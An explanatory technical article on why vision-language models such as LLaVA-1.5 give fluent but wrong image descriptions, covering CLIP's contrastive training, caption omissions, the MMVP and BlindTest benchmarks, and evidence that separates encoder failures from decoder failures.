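# Fluent image descriptions and non-humanlike visual encodings in vision-language models

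## How a vision-language model turns an image into words

A vision-language model is a computer program that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and screenshots, and describe surroundings to users who cannot see them. Most consist of an image-recognition part, a language model, and a small part that connects the two.

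In an invented example, a photograph shows a brown dog standing on a lawn in profile, facing the left edge of the picture. Asked to describe it, a model answers that a brown dog is standing on the grass in the sunshine, facing right, with its ears raised. A person might have written that sentence, and everything in it is correct except the direction. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), a study of visual errors in the models of its time, includes the test question "Is the dog facing left or right?" A model could lose the direction at several points between the pixels and the sentence, and the sentence would be equally fluent in each case.

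### From pixels to visual tokens

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an open model. The model is old by now, but its parts are simple enough to trace. It takes images of 336 by 336 pixels (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). Its vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers), cuts the dog photograph into square patches 14 pixels on a side. This makes 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues showed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) that a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, can work directly on such a sequence of patches.

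Each patch becomes one vector, and the encoder adds a code for the patch's position. So from the start, the vectors for the dog's muzzle encode a position on the left, and those for its tail encode a position on the right. No single patch contains the direction the dog faces, because that depends on where the head is relative to the tail. Some later step has to combine the two positions.

The step that combines patches is attention. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, set it out in the standard form: three learned matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value, and then

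$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The product of a patch's query with another patch's key gives a score, the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the patch receives the weighted sum of the values. In the encoder every patch can draw on every other, through 24 layers. By the end, the vector for the muzzle may well carry something about the body behind it.

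*X-LLaVA* (2024) describes the output as 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. That makes 589,824 numbers, more than the 338,688 colour values in the original picture. Lack of space is therefore unlikely to be why the dog's direction is lost. What the vectors contain depends on what the encoder learned to represent during training.

The projector is the set of layers that then converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can process. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) presented the first LLaVA, whose projector was a single matrix $W$. The conversion can be written as $H = W \cdot Z$, where $Z$ is the encoder's vectors and $H$ is the result. LLaVA-1.5's projector has two layers with a nonlinear function between them. In the configuration that *X-LLaVA* describes, these layers expand each vector to 5,120 numbers, the size of a word vector in the language model. Each converted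 vector is a visual token. It occupies a position in the input where a word could go, but it need not correspond to any actual word.

The last part is the language decoder, a language model that takes the visual tokens and the user's question as input and generates the answer. Attention in the decoder runs one way, so words can draw on the visual tokens before them, but visual tokens cannot draw on later words. Most models of this design put the image before the question, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, the question has no influence on how the decoder represents the image. The visual tokens must therefore encode the dog's direction in a usable form before any question about it appears in the input.

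### What matching captions rewards

The encoder in LLaVA-1.5 comes from CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For efficiency, they chose an easier task than producing captions. Given a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ texts, the encoders had to identify which of the $N \times N$ possible pairings actually occurred.

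CLIP condenses each image into one embedding $v_i$ and each text into one embedding $u_j$, both scaled to length one. Their product is then the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Dividing by a learned temperature $\tau$ gives the score $s_{ij} = v_i^{\top}u_j/\tau$. Training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

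The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true caption among all captions in the batch, and the second is the probability it assigns to the true image among all images in the batch. The loss falls as true pairs score higher relative to false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs.

If people would caption both the dog photograph and its mirror image "my dog in the garden", the two images have the same true and false captions, so the same scores are best for both. Training then doesn't reward the encoder for giving them different embeddings. Even a caption that mentions which way the dog faces helps only a little, because "brown dog, lawn" is usually enough to find the right text among 32,768, unless the batch contains a second brown dog on a lawn facing the other way. Some researchers blame the easiness of the task more than the captions,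 and deliberately add examples that are easy to confuse ("hard negatives") to each batch.

However, this training doesn't force the encoder to discard the direction. Radford and colleagues altered their training images only by taking a random square crop, so they never taught the encoder to treat an image and its mirror image as the same. The loss also acts on a single embedding per image, whereas LLaVA-1.5's decoder receives the 576 patch vectors. A detail missing from the embedding may still be present in those vectors.

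*Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2023) gave a mathematical version of the argument. It proved, for an idealized model of how images and texts come about, that contrastive training isolates the factors that image and text share. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended this to captions that omit properties or get them wrong. In their example, the caption "A cat that is red color" for a large black cat omits the size and gets the color wrong. They prove that both kinds of property drop out of the learned representation. Intuitively, their loss pulls the image's vector toward the caption's vector, and if the caption omits the cat's size, the image's vector can match it reliably only by not varying with size either.

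The proof covers the best possible solution, with unlimited data, of a substitute loss that has one term for closeness and one for spreading the vectors out. It does not cover CLIP itself, and Cai and colleagues state that the substitute loss and the practical one need not have the same optimum. The theorem gives a reason to expect omitted details to be weak in CLIP's embeddings, but only measurement can show how weak they are in a real encoder and in its patch vectors.

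Self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2 learn from images alone, so caption writers' habits don't affect what these encoders retain. *Eyes Wide Shut?* used DINOv2 as the reference for finding CLIP-blind pairs, which are visibly different images with nearly identical CLIP embeddings.

### What captions leave out

Captions leave out much of what a picture shows. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) compared captions with 500 photographs in which annotators had labelled everything visible. On average, a picture had 8.04 main objects and a caption named 2.7 of them.

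*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) explains the pattern in these omissions with the linguist Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which say that speakers try to give as much information as the occasion needs and no more. Someone captioning a photo of two pets would write "a cat and a dog". Adding that the cat is left of the dog would suggest that the arrangement matters, and would leave unclear whose left is meant. "A group of cats" is usually enough, and "six cats" would require counting. People also don't normally mention what is absent from a picture.

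To see how rare such language is, Kamath and colleagues searched LAION, a public collection of web images with their accompanying text, for spatial phrases such as "right of". They found them in 0.3% of the texts. After checking a sample of 100 by hand to exclude cases like "right of way", they estimated that 0.1% of the texts actually describe a visible spatial relation. By comparison, 3.2% contain the word "black", and an estimated 1.7% give a real count of objects. The original CLIP was trained on different data, which OpenAI has kept private, and a dog's direction is not quite the same as the position of one object beside another, but it seems safe to assume that people mention a dog's direction about as rarely.

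Later training does not automatically fix this. LLaVA-1.5's developers asked for object counts and relative positions in their instruction data, much of which GPT-4 wrote. Kamath and colleagues found more spatial language there, an estimated 4.7%, but also descriptions with "left of" where the picture shows "right of". The dog sentence, with its wrong direction, could have been in the training set. Human annotators can do better if asked. Those who worked on PixMo, part of the data for the open model Molmo, were explicitly told to include counts and positions.

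### The encoders of newer models

Much of the evidence on encoders comes from CLIP and its close relatives, and newer models differ somewhat from the LLaVA-1.5 recipe. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the open families Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and Ovis 2.5. All still join a vision encoder to a language model, but Ovis 2.5, for example, processes images at their original resolution, and InternVL has greatly scaled up its encoder.

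Developers of vision-language models also often keep training the encoder. LLaVA-1.5 keeps CLIP's encoder frozen, with its weights fixed, but one stage of the Qwen-VL recipe that Vo describes trains the encoder and decoder together on questions, captions and text in images. LLaVA-OneVision's encoder started as SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, and was also trained further with its decoder. With this kind of training, errors in the model's answers can change the encoder directly, so a question about a dog's direction can teach it to encode details that the original captions did not reward.

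Anyone can download an open model's weights and inspect its vectors, but the training data is not always available. Kamath and colleagues count the Qwen models they used among those with partly or wholly closed training data. They also note that details of data collection and training are not public for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5, three closed models from 2024. When a model's weights are also private, outside researchers can study its answers but not its encoder.

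### Why the sentence is fluent either way

LLaVA-1.5's decoder, Vicuna, was a finished chat model before it received its first visual token. Its developers then trained the projector on image-caption pairs, with encoder and decoder frozen, and afterwards tuned projector and decoder on instructions and answers about images. Throughout, the decoder produces one word (strictly, one word-piece) at a time, according to

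$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid \mathbf{v})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},\mathbf{v}),$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ stands for the visual tokens and $t_i$ for the $i$-th word. Every word depends on the image and on the words before it, and the formula does not fix the proportion. After "a brown dog is standing on the", the word "grass" is a good guess with no image at all. What the decoder expects from text alone is its language prior.

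A few facts from the picture (dog, brown, lawn, daylight) can thus support a full paragraph. The language prior supplies the grammar, the order in which people usually mention things, and details that tend to go with dogs on lawns, many of which will happen to be true. If the description gives the dog's direction and the visual tokens do not help, the decoder chooses "left" or "right" from the prior, and the wording does not show that it is a guess.

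Training does little to discourage this. Each word adds $-\log p$ to the loss, where $p$ is the probability the decoder gave that word, so a decoder that gives "left" and "right" equal odds has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, on that word. The other thirty-nine words of a forty-word description are unaffected, and most descriptions never mention direction.

### From fluent descriptions to shared concepts

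A vision-language model can describe images as people do without having the same concepts they have. Its decoder learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which is enough to make it sound human. When a person describes a dog as facing left, listeners assume that she could also pick it out from a row of dogs facing right. That assumption is reasonable for people because there is rarely a good explanation for such a description other than having the concept.

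Vo's textbook takes a view close to this inference. It treats images and texts as projections of one underlying state of the world, and a vision-language model as a system that learns a hidden representation common to both. But this representation is shared only between images and texts inside one model, and by the reasoning of Cai and colleagues it would contain only what captions mention. A stronger argument is that capable models converge on one representation because they all model the same world. That argument bears on the comparison with people and needs its own evidence.

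"The same concepts" can also mean at least three things, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another.

The weakest standard is that the model and a person use the same words in the same situations. Both say "dog" for pictures of dogs and "facing left" for most pictures of dogs facing left. People who cannot tell red from green meet this standard for many objects because they have learned the colors from others, for example that ripe tomatoes are red.

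A second sense concerns similarity structure. People judge some pairs of pictures more alike than others, and the cosine similarities between a model's embeddings also rank pairs by likeness. The two rankings agree if, for example, both place the dog nearer to a wolf than to a garden chair. A model could agree with people over a large and varied set of pictures even if its embeddings had lost all information about left and right, because direction contributes so little to overall likeness. It could also tell left from right perfectly and still rank pairs in an order that no person would choose.

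In the most demanding sense, a shared concept is a distinction that the model and a human both draw in similar cases and both use in answering. If so, the answer should change from "left" to "right" when only the dog's direction is reversed, and stay the same when only the breed or the lawn changes. One correct answer shows very little, because a guess between two options is right half the time. The inference depends on this sense of "shared concept", which is also the one worth arguing about.

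### Two ways to get the dog wrong

A representation failure is an error that occurs because the encoder never encoded the needed visual information. If the photograph and its mirror image produced identical vectors, the projector and decoder would receive the same input for both, and no improvement to either part could separate them. *Eyes Wide Shut?* similarly argues that if CLIP encodes two visibly different images alike, at least one encoding is probably ambiguous. However, later layers can enlarge a small difference between two similar vectors, so high similarity suggests a representation failure but doesn't prove one.

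A utilization failure is an error that a model makes even though its encoder captured the needed information. The projector may have lost that information, the decoder may have failed to retrieve it, or a strong language prior may have outweighed it. Liu and colleagues describe such cases, where visual information is present inside the language model but "not surfaced to the output".

Either failure can produce the same wrong sentence about the same dog, so telling them apart requires access to the vectors or experiments that change them. In a representation failure, the model has no visual distinction between left and right for this picture, and the decoder's "facing right" only appears to reflect one. In a utilization failure, the distinction exists inside the model but doesn't affect the answer. The model still lacks the concept in the demanding sense, but its visual features could have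 supported a correct answer.

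## Image pairs that the vision encoder places close together

*Eyes Wide Shut?* provides the best-known evidence for representation failures. The study aimed to find pictures that CLIP encodes badly without deciding in advance which details the model would miss.

To build the Multimodal Visual Patterns (MMVP) benchmark, researchers computed embeddings for images from ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics with both a CLIP encoder and DINOv2. They kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, then wrote questions about differences they could see, such as whether a butterfly's wings are open or closed. The benchmark has 150 pairs and 300 questions.

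Models received each question separately, with one image. A pair counted only if both answers were right, so a model that guessed would get 25%. Four volunteers answered an average of 95.7% of the questions correctly, which would give them about 92% of the pairs if their errors fell at random. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model of late 2023, got 38.7% of the pairs. Google's Gemini also beat chance, but the other models, including LLaVA-1.5 at 24.7%, did not.

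A model can score near 25% on pairs without guessing. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, reran the benchmark on a smaller LLaVA-1.5, which answered 61.7% of questions and 25.3% of pairs correctly. These scores imply that it got 38 pairs fully right, 109 half right and only 3 fully wrong, whereas a guesser would get about as many pairs fully wrong as fully right. Since the two images in a pair call for different answers, the model must have given the same answer twice in each half-right pair. In the 41 pairs where it changed its answer between the images, it got both answers right 38 times. That would be very unlikely if no information about the differences between the images had reached the decoder.

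*Eyes Wide Shut?* attributes GPT-4V's errors to vision rather than language, partly because its score hardly changed when the researchers swapped the order of the options (40.3%) or labelled them with numbers instead of letters (37.3%). This makes a general preference for option (a) an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out a language prior, because a decoder biased toward butterflies with open wings would favour that answer in either format.

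### Nine patterns and larger encoders

To find out what the pairs had in common, the researchers gave GPT-4 the text of the questions and options and asked it for general patterns. They arrived at nine:

- orientation and direction
- presence of specific features
- state and condition (is the flag blowing in the wind?)
- quantity and count
- position and relation to other things
- color and appearance
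- structural and physical characteristics
- text
- viewpoint and perspective

They then built a second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, for CLIP-type models that have no language decoder. It replaces the questions with short descriptions, and a model has to match both images of a pair with the right ones. Each pattern has 15 pairs. Here are the scores of six of the ten encoders they tested, as percentages of pairs, with five of the nine patterns:

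| Encoder (image size in pixels) | Parameters, millions | Orientation | Count | State | Color | Viewpoint | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L (224) | 428 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 53.3 | 13.3 | 19.3 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L (336) | 428 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L (224) | 428 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 66.7 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 23.7 |
| SigLIP ViT-SO (224) | 877 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 53.3 | 66.7 | 53.3 | 37.8 |
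| DFN ViT-H (224) | 987 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 73.3 | 66.7 | 53.3 | 39.3 |
| EVA02 ViT-bigE (224) | 5,045 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

*Eyes Wide Shut?* concludes that larger networks and more training data helped with only two patterns, color and state. None of the ten encoders scored above 26.7% on orientation. The largest model, with five billion parameters, did worse overall than the DFN encoder, which is a fifth of its size.

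The count of two improved patterns is not very reliable, though. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) points out that with 15 pairs in a category, each pair changes the score by 6.67 points, so individual category scores from one run should not be interpreted. OpenAI's color score drops from 53.3% to 20.0% between two versions of the same encoder, a difference of five pairs. Viewpoint, at 53.3% for both SigLIP and DFN, could have been a third improved pattern. The averages over all 135 pairs are steadier, and the gap there between 19% and 39% is too large to be noise.

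Newer training methods have raised these averages without solving the benchmark. *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) combines a training signal like CLIP's with a task in which a diffusion model (an image generator) reconstructs pictures from their encodings. It reports gains of 14.1 points for OpenAI's ViT-L and 8.9 points for MetaCLIP's, larger than those from two earlier methods that also used image generators. Adding these gains to the 2024 scores in the table would put both encoders at about 33%, somewhat better than chance on a task that people find easy. These scores are for encoders alone, and other tests measure counting and orientation in complete current models.

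### Do the decoder's errors follow the encoder's?

If CLIP's blind spots cause the errors of models built on it, those models should do poorly on the same patterns as CLIP. *Eyes Wide Shut?* tested this by computing the Pearson correlation between CLIP's score and each model's score across the nine patterns. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, another open model with a CLIP encoder.

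Nine points are very few for a correlation, and each is an average over few questions. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.97 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.09 to 0.93 for InstructBLIP. The low end of the InstructBLIP interval would mean almost no relationship.

Even a firm correlation would not establish the cause. Captions seldom mention direction, so any model trained on captioned images might be weak on direction, whatever its encoder. The closed models in the same comparison give reason to take this possibility seriously. Bard's correlation with CLIP was 0.79 and Gemini's 0.72, both higher than InstructBLIP's, although the study does not list either as explicitly using CLIP. GPT-4V's was lower, at 0.31. The study suggests that CLIP's limitations affect Bard and Gemini too, but it seems at least as likely that some patterns are harder than others for any model trained on captioned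 images.

### Mixing in a second encoder

The study also includes an experiment, which is better evidence than a correlation. If CLIP's features lack the details, adding features from an encoder that has them should help. The researchers tried two versions of this approach, which they called a mixture of features, using DINOv2 as the second encoder.

The additive version blends the two encoders' vectors before the projector, so that each patch has one vector, for example 25% CLIP and 75% DINOv2. Using that blend instead of pure CLIP features raised the first LLaVA's MMVP score from 5.5% to 18.7%, but lowered its score on a separate instruction-following test from 81.8 to 75.8. With pure DINOv2 features, the instruction-following score fell to 68.5. DINOv2 was not trained to match images with text, which may be why its vectors are harder for a language decoder to use.

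The interleaved version avoids most of this loss. Each encoder gets its own projector, and the decoder receives both sets of visual tokens, alternating in their original spatial order. This raised the first LLaVA's score from 5.5% to 16.7% with no loss on the instruction test. LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 24.7% to 31.3%, but the model used twice as many visual tokens and scored two to three points lower on several general benchmarks, including one that requires reading text in images.

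So the encoder does matter, but the result with pure DINOv2 features suggests that it is not the whole problem. The researchers chose every pair in MMVP because DINOv2 places the two images far apart. Yet with DINOv2 as its only encoder, LLaVA got just 13.4% of the pairs right, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Part of that may be due to its poorer grasp of instructions, but a clear separation between two images in the encoder was plainly not enough for the decoder to answer correctly.

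The selection also gives DINOv2 an advantage on this benchmark that it might not have elsewhere. Reversing the thresholds would select pairs that DINOv2 places close together and CLIP places far apart, and adding CLIP would presumably improve results on a test made from those pairs.

### What a high cosine leaves open

The inference from a high cosine to lost information can be checked with two short vectors. Let $u = (10, 1)$ and $v = (10, -1)$. Then

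$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{10\cdot 10+1\cdot(-1)}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{101}}=\frac{99}{101}\approx 0.98,$$

which is well above the 0.95 that defines a CLIP-blind pair. Yet the sign of the second coordinate separates the two perfectly. If that coordinate is 1 whenever a dog faces left and $-1$ whenever it faces right, then nothing about direction is missing. A layer that multiplies the second coordinate by ten turns the vectors into $(10, 10)$ and $(10, -10)$, which have a cosine of zero. A projector could learn to do this if its training rewarded it.

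The cosine is high here because both vectors have the same large first coordinate. Subtracting the common part $(10, 0)$ from $u$ and $v$ leaves vectors that point in opposite directions, with a cosine of $-1$. Real CLIP image embeddings also have a sizeable part in common, because they lie on a shell that is not centered at the origin, as Levi and Gilboa (2024) showed in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*. They also proved that an image's cosine with the average embedding gives a good estimate of its average cosine with all other images. A cosine of 0.95 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how similar two arbitrary images are in the same model, and DINOv2's 0.6 may not be on the same scale.

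Now suppose the second coordinate varies by five in either direction depending on the light or the breed of dog. Then we can no longer tell from its sign which way the dog faces, even though the cosine between $u$ and $v$ is unchanged. Two vectors of length one with cosine $c$ are $\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart, or 0.32 at the threshold of 0.95. Whether 0.32 is a lot depends on how much the embeddings vary for reasons unrelated to the question, which one pair's cosine doesn't measure.

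Li and colleagues make the same point with the vectors $(10, 11, 12)$ and $(12, 11, 10)$, whose cosine is about 0.989 although their coordinates are in opposite order. They take this as a sign that a nonlinear decoder can extract what a cosine misses. A linear decoder is enough, since subtracting the third coordinate from the first gives $-2$ for the first vector and $2$ for the second.

Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, tested real images from an old and very easy set of cat and dog photographs. When they used one photograph to retrieve others of the same animal by cosine, CLIP scored only 87.1, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone, scored 81.8. DINOv2's lower score counts against earlier researchers' explanation for results like CLIP's, which was that its distances between images are badly calibrated because its training compares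 images only with texts. With 16 labelled examples of each animal to show which differences mattered, CLIP classified 99.7% of the photographs correctly, so its encodings do contain the information needed to tell cats from dogs. A plain cosine mixes that information with everything else that makes two photographs alike, such as the background or the style. DINOv2's cosines have the same weakness, which makes them a questionable standard for which images really differ.

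### One vector for matching, 576 for the decoder

The inference has a second gap. The definition of CLIP-blind pairs uses cosine similarities between CLIP's pooled embeddings, one per image, but LLaVA-1.5's decoder receives patch vectors. To make the pooled embedding, CLIP's transformer adds an extra vector to the sequence of patches. This vector collects information from the patches through attention, and CLIP converts its final state into the embedding that it compares with captions. For the ViT-L encoder, the pooled embedding has 768 numbers, while the 576 patch vectors have 589,824 in total.

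A simplified encoder might have only two patches and represent a dog's head as the vector $h$ and its tail as the vector $t$. The dog facing left gives the sequence $(h, t)$, and its mirror image gives $(t, h)$. If the encoder pools by averaging, both images become $(h+t)/2$, with a cosine similarity of exactly 1, but the two sequences remain easy to tell apart. Real pooling loses less information because the patches carry position codes and the weights differ between patches. But two images with identical pooled embeddings could still reach the decoder as different inputs.

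Pooling works less well for crowded pictures. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) found that the average cosine between photographs and the labels of the objects in them falls as the number of objects grows. Beyond six to eight objects, images of random noise are about as close to those labels as the photographs are. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because if $k$ labels have embeddings at right angles to each other, a single vector equally close to all of them can have a cosine of at most $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each, or about 0.35 for eight. This particular limit doesn't apply to the decoder, which gets a separate vector for every patch.

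### Left and right with the same encoder

Li and colleagues tested the encoder explanation directly by comparing CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, which contains the same frozen CLIP encoder. They used What'sUp, a benchmark of staged photographs in which only the position of one object changes, for example a dog to the left of a table, to the right of it, on it or under it. They split each set of four photographs into two pairs. The CLIP embeddings of the left/right pairs have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, which is higher than the MMVP threshold.

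CLIP matched both pictures to the right captions in 1.9% of the left/right pairs in the first of the benchmark's two subsets. It chose the same caption for both pictures about 94% of the time, as expected from nearly identical embeddings. LLaVA-1.5 got 98.1% of the same pairs right, and all the left/right pairs in the second subset. Cosine similarity was also a poor guide to which pairs were hard. On/under pairs have a lower average cosine similarity, about 0.97, yet LLaVA-1.5 got only 60.2% of them right.

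This rules out a representation failure for these photographs, but it is less clear how far the result extends. When LLaVA-1.5 chose among all four captions, it was right for 62.1% of the pictures in the first subset and got all four pictures of a set right only 14.6% of the time. It may also be easier to encode which side of a table a dog is on than which way the dog faces.

CLIP fails even though its image encoder's output contains the information it needs. To find out why, Li and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on LLaVA-1.5's training data, added captions with "left" and "right" swapped as hard negatives, and replaced its text encoder with one made from a large language model. With the image encoder frozen, accuracy on left and right stayed close to 50%. They conclude that the problem is probably CLIP's matching score, a single product of two vectors, which may be too limited to express every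 relation between a picture and a text.

But their comparison changes two things at once. Every retrained CLIP still used the pooled embedding, whereas LLaVA-1.5 had the patch vectors. The patch vectors may clearly encode left and right even if the pooled embedding loses most of that information. If so, *Eyes Wide Shut?* would be right about the embedding and wrong only about what the decoder receives. The ablations don't show whether this is the case. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they lacked the resources to train CLIP from scratch or with larger batches.

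### How much of MMVP is a utilization failure?

LLaVA-1.5's success with staged photographs still leaves its 25.3% on MMVP to explain. Li and colleagues tried two things, both without touching the encoder.

They first changed how the model picks its words. A method called M3ID computes the scores for each next word twice, with the image ($l_c$) and without it ($l_u$), so that the second set reflects the language prior alone. Unless the model is already confident, it then uses

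$$l_c+\left(e^{\lambda t}-1\right)\left(l_c-l_u\right),$$

where $t$ is the position of the word in the answer. This favors words that the image makes more likely. With $\lambda = 0.15$, the weight on the difference is 0.16 for the first word and about 3.5 for the tenth, on the theory that the influence of the image fades as the answer gets longer. The MMVP score rose from 25.3% to 31.3%. That is only nine more pairs, but it equals the best score that *Eyes Wide Shut?* achieved with LLaVA-1.5 by adding a whole second encoder.

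The other change relaxed the scoring. A model that assigns "open" a probability of 90% for the open butterfly and 70% for the closed one fails under the usual scoring, because it answers "open" both times. It passes under the relaxed scoring because it gives "open" a higher probability for the open butterfly. Chance under this scoring is 50%. LLaVA-1.5 scored 73.3%, and CLIP's own embeddings, scored by cosine similarity, reached 64.0%.

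LLaVA-1.5 leaned the wrong way on 40 of the 150 pairs. If it had no relevant information about those and guessed correctly on as many similar pairs, it was guessing on about 80 pairs and had relevant information about the other 70. It answered only 38 pairs fully correctly under the original scoring. By this estimate, about 30 pairs are utilization failures, in which the information reached the decoder's word probabilities but was too weak to change the answer. The 80 or so guesses could be representation failures, or the projector or decoder could have lost the detail. This test cannot distinguish these possibilities, which would require probes at each stage of the model.

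### Which color belongs to which object

The clearest evidence about the pooled embedding itself concerns which color belongs to which shape. When CLIP is shown an orange square and a blue triangle, it is about as likely to choose the caption "a blue square and an orange triangle" as the correct one. Researchers call this bag-of-words behavior because CLIP seems to treat a picture or a sentence as a loose collection of concepts.

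Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, asked whether the embeddings lack this information or CLIP loses it only when comparing them. On three sets of computer-generated scenes, CLIP chose the right caption over the swapped one 50% to 56% of the time. They then trained a linear probe for each object on the image embeddings alone, so one probe predicted the color of the cube and another the color of the sphere. On test scenes containing only combinations of color and object that were absent from training, the probes were right 95% to 99% of the time. Probes on the text embeddings did at least as well.

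Chance accuracy, 12% with eight colors, is too low a baseline because a probe could be right half the time if the encoder recorded only which two colors were in the scene. The researchers trained such a bag-of-words encoder as a control. Probes on its image embeddings reached 66%, compared with 96% for CLIP on the same kind of scene. Accuracy on CLIP's image embeddings falls as scenes contain more objects, from about 90% with two to around 60% with many, while the text probes stay above 80%.

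If the image embedding and the text embedding each contain the pairing of colors and objects, a fixed conversion between them might be enough to restore the match. Koishigarina and colleagues replaced CLIP's usual score $x^{\top}t$, for an image embedding $x$ and a text embedding $t$, with $x^{\top}At$, where $A$ is a matrix. They left both encoders frozen and trained only $A$, using captions with the colors swapped as negatives. Accuracy on the three sets rose to between 94% and 97%. A matrix applied to the text side cannot add anything to the image embedding, so the image embedding must already have contained the pairing. The gains were smaller on photographs. For example, accuracy on captions with swapped words in the SugarCrepe benchmark rose from 62% to 74%.

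*Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) found a similar pattern for object shapes. It searched a set of synthetic shapes with text queries, and the errors were concentrated on look-alikes, especially pentagons and hexagons. With unmodified SigLIP embeddings, the first result was correct for 3.5% of queries. Adding a first stage labelled "Ridge", the usual name for a regularized linear regression, raised this to 72.3%.

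CLIP's training plausibly explains this. An encoder can learn to represent which color goes with which object because that helps it represent scenes in general. But matching images with captions almost never depends on this information, so training does not lead the image and text encoders to represent it in the same way. The same may not hold for left and right. Koishigarina and colleagues excluded spatial relations from their main tests, and Li and colleagues found no comparable fix in their frozen-encoder experiments.

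Another of their experiments is relevant to complete models. The task is to decide whether a picture full of green spheres and red cubes also contains a red sphere, which shares its color with the cubes and its shape with the other spheres. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the picture. Earlier researchers had tested LLaVA-1.5 on the original version of this task, and it did poorly. If the two sets of pictures are comparable, LLaVA-1.5 did poorly on a task that a linear classifier can do with a single CLIP embedding.

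## Tests of counting, orientation and fine detail

Behavioral tests require only a picture, a question and the model's answer, so they work on both open and closed models. Researchers have also used them for long enough to show how much models have improved.

### Circles, letters and grids

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, built BlindTest, a set of seven tasks that use only simple lines, shapes and letters. They modelled it on eye examinations and expected people to get every question right. Four leading models of the time (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) averaged 58.07%, where guessing would give 24%. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 77.84%. Here are the results in percent, with circles and pentagons listed separately:

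| Task | Guessing | Average of four models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the intersections of two line plots | 33.3 | 56.8 | 75.4 |
| Say whether two circles overlap or touch | 50.0 | 86.7 | 93.6 |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 5.8 | 79.4 | 87.9 |
| Count overlapping circles | 20.0 | 39.4 | 66.5 |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20.0 | 31.0 | 77.7 |
| Count nested squares | 25.0 | 75.0 | 92.1 |
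| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 4.6 | 47.4 | 74.3 |
| Count the paths between two subway stations | 33.3 | 48.9 | 58.2 |

For the two-circle task, the researchers drew 768 pictures of two filled circles of equal size, set at sixteen distances ranging from an overlap of a quarter of the diameter to a gap of half the diameter. Models did worst when the circles just touched or nearly touched, but GPT-4o made mistakes even at the widest gap. The average score of 86.7% is less impressive than it looks, because ten of the sixteen distances leave a gap and a model that always answered "no" would score at least 62.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered "no" when the circles were close.

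In the test of counting overlapping circles, each picture contains five to nine circles in two rows, like the Olympic logo. With five circles, all four models were right at least 83% of the time. With six, accuracy fell to near zero for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a picture with more than five circles, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time. Its score of 20.25% is almost exactly what it would have got by always answering "five", since a fifth of the pictures have five circles. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues attribute this bias toward "five" to the familiarity of the logo.

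The models might also have misunderstood the questions, or been unable to count that high. To test this, the researchers moved the shapes apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 66% to 100% on circles and from 78% to 100% on pentagons, and Claude 3 Sonnet reached at least 96%. Others improved less. Gemini 1.5 Pro still had trouble with more than six shapes, and the open model LLaVA-OneVision (72 billion parameters) got 72% with separate circles. In the circled-letter task, putting three spaces between the letters brought Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 95%. It named a neighboring letter in only 12 of its 40 remaining errors. In most of the others, it read the oval as part of the letter ("@" for "a") or answered "g" when the letter was "q".

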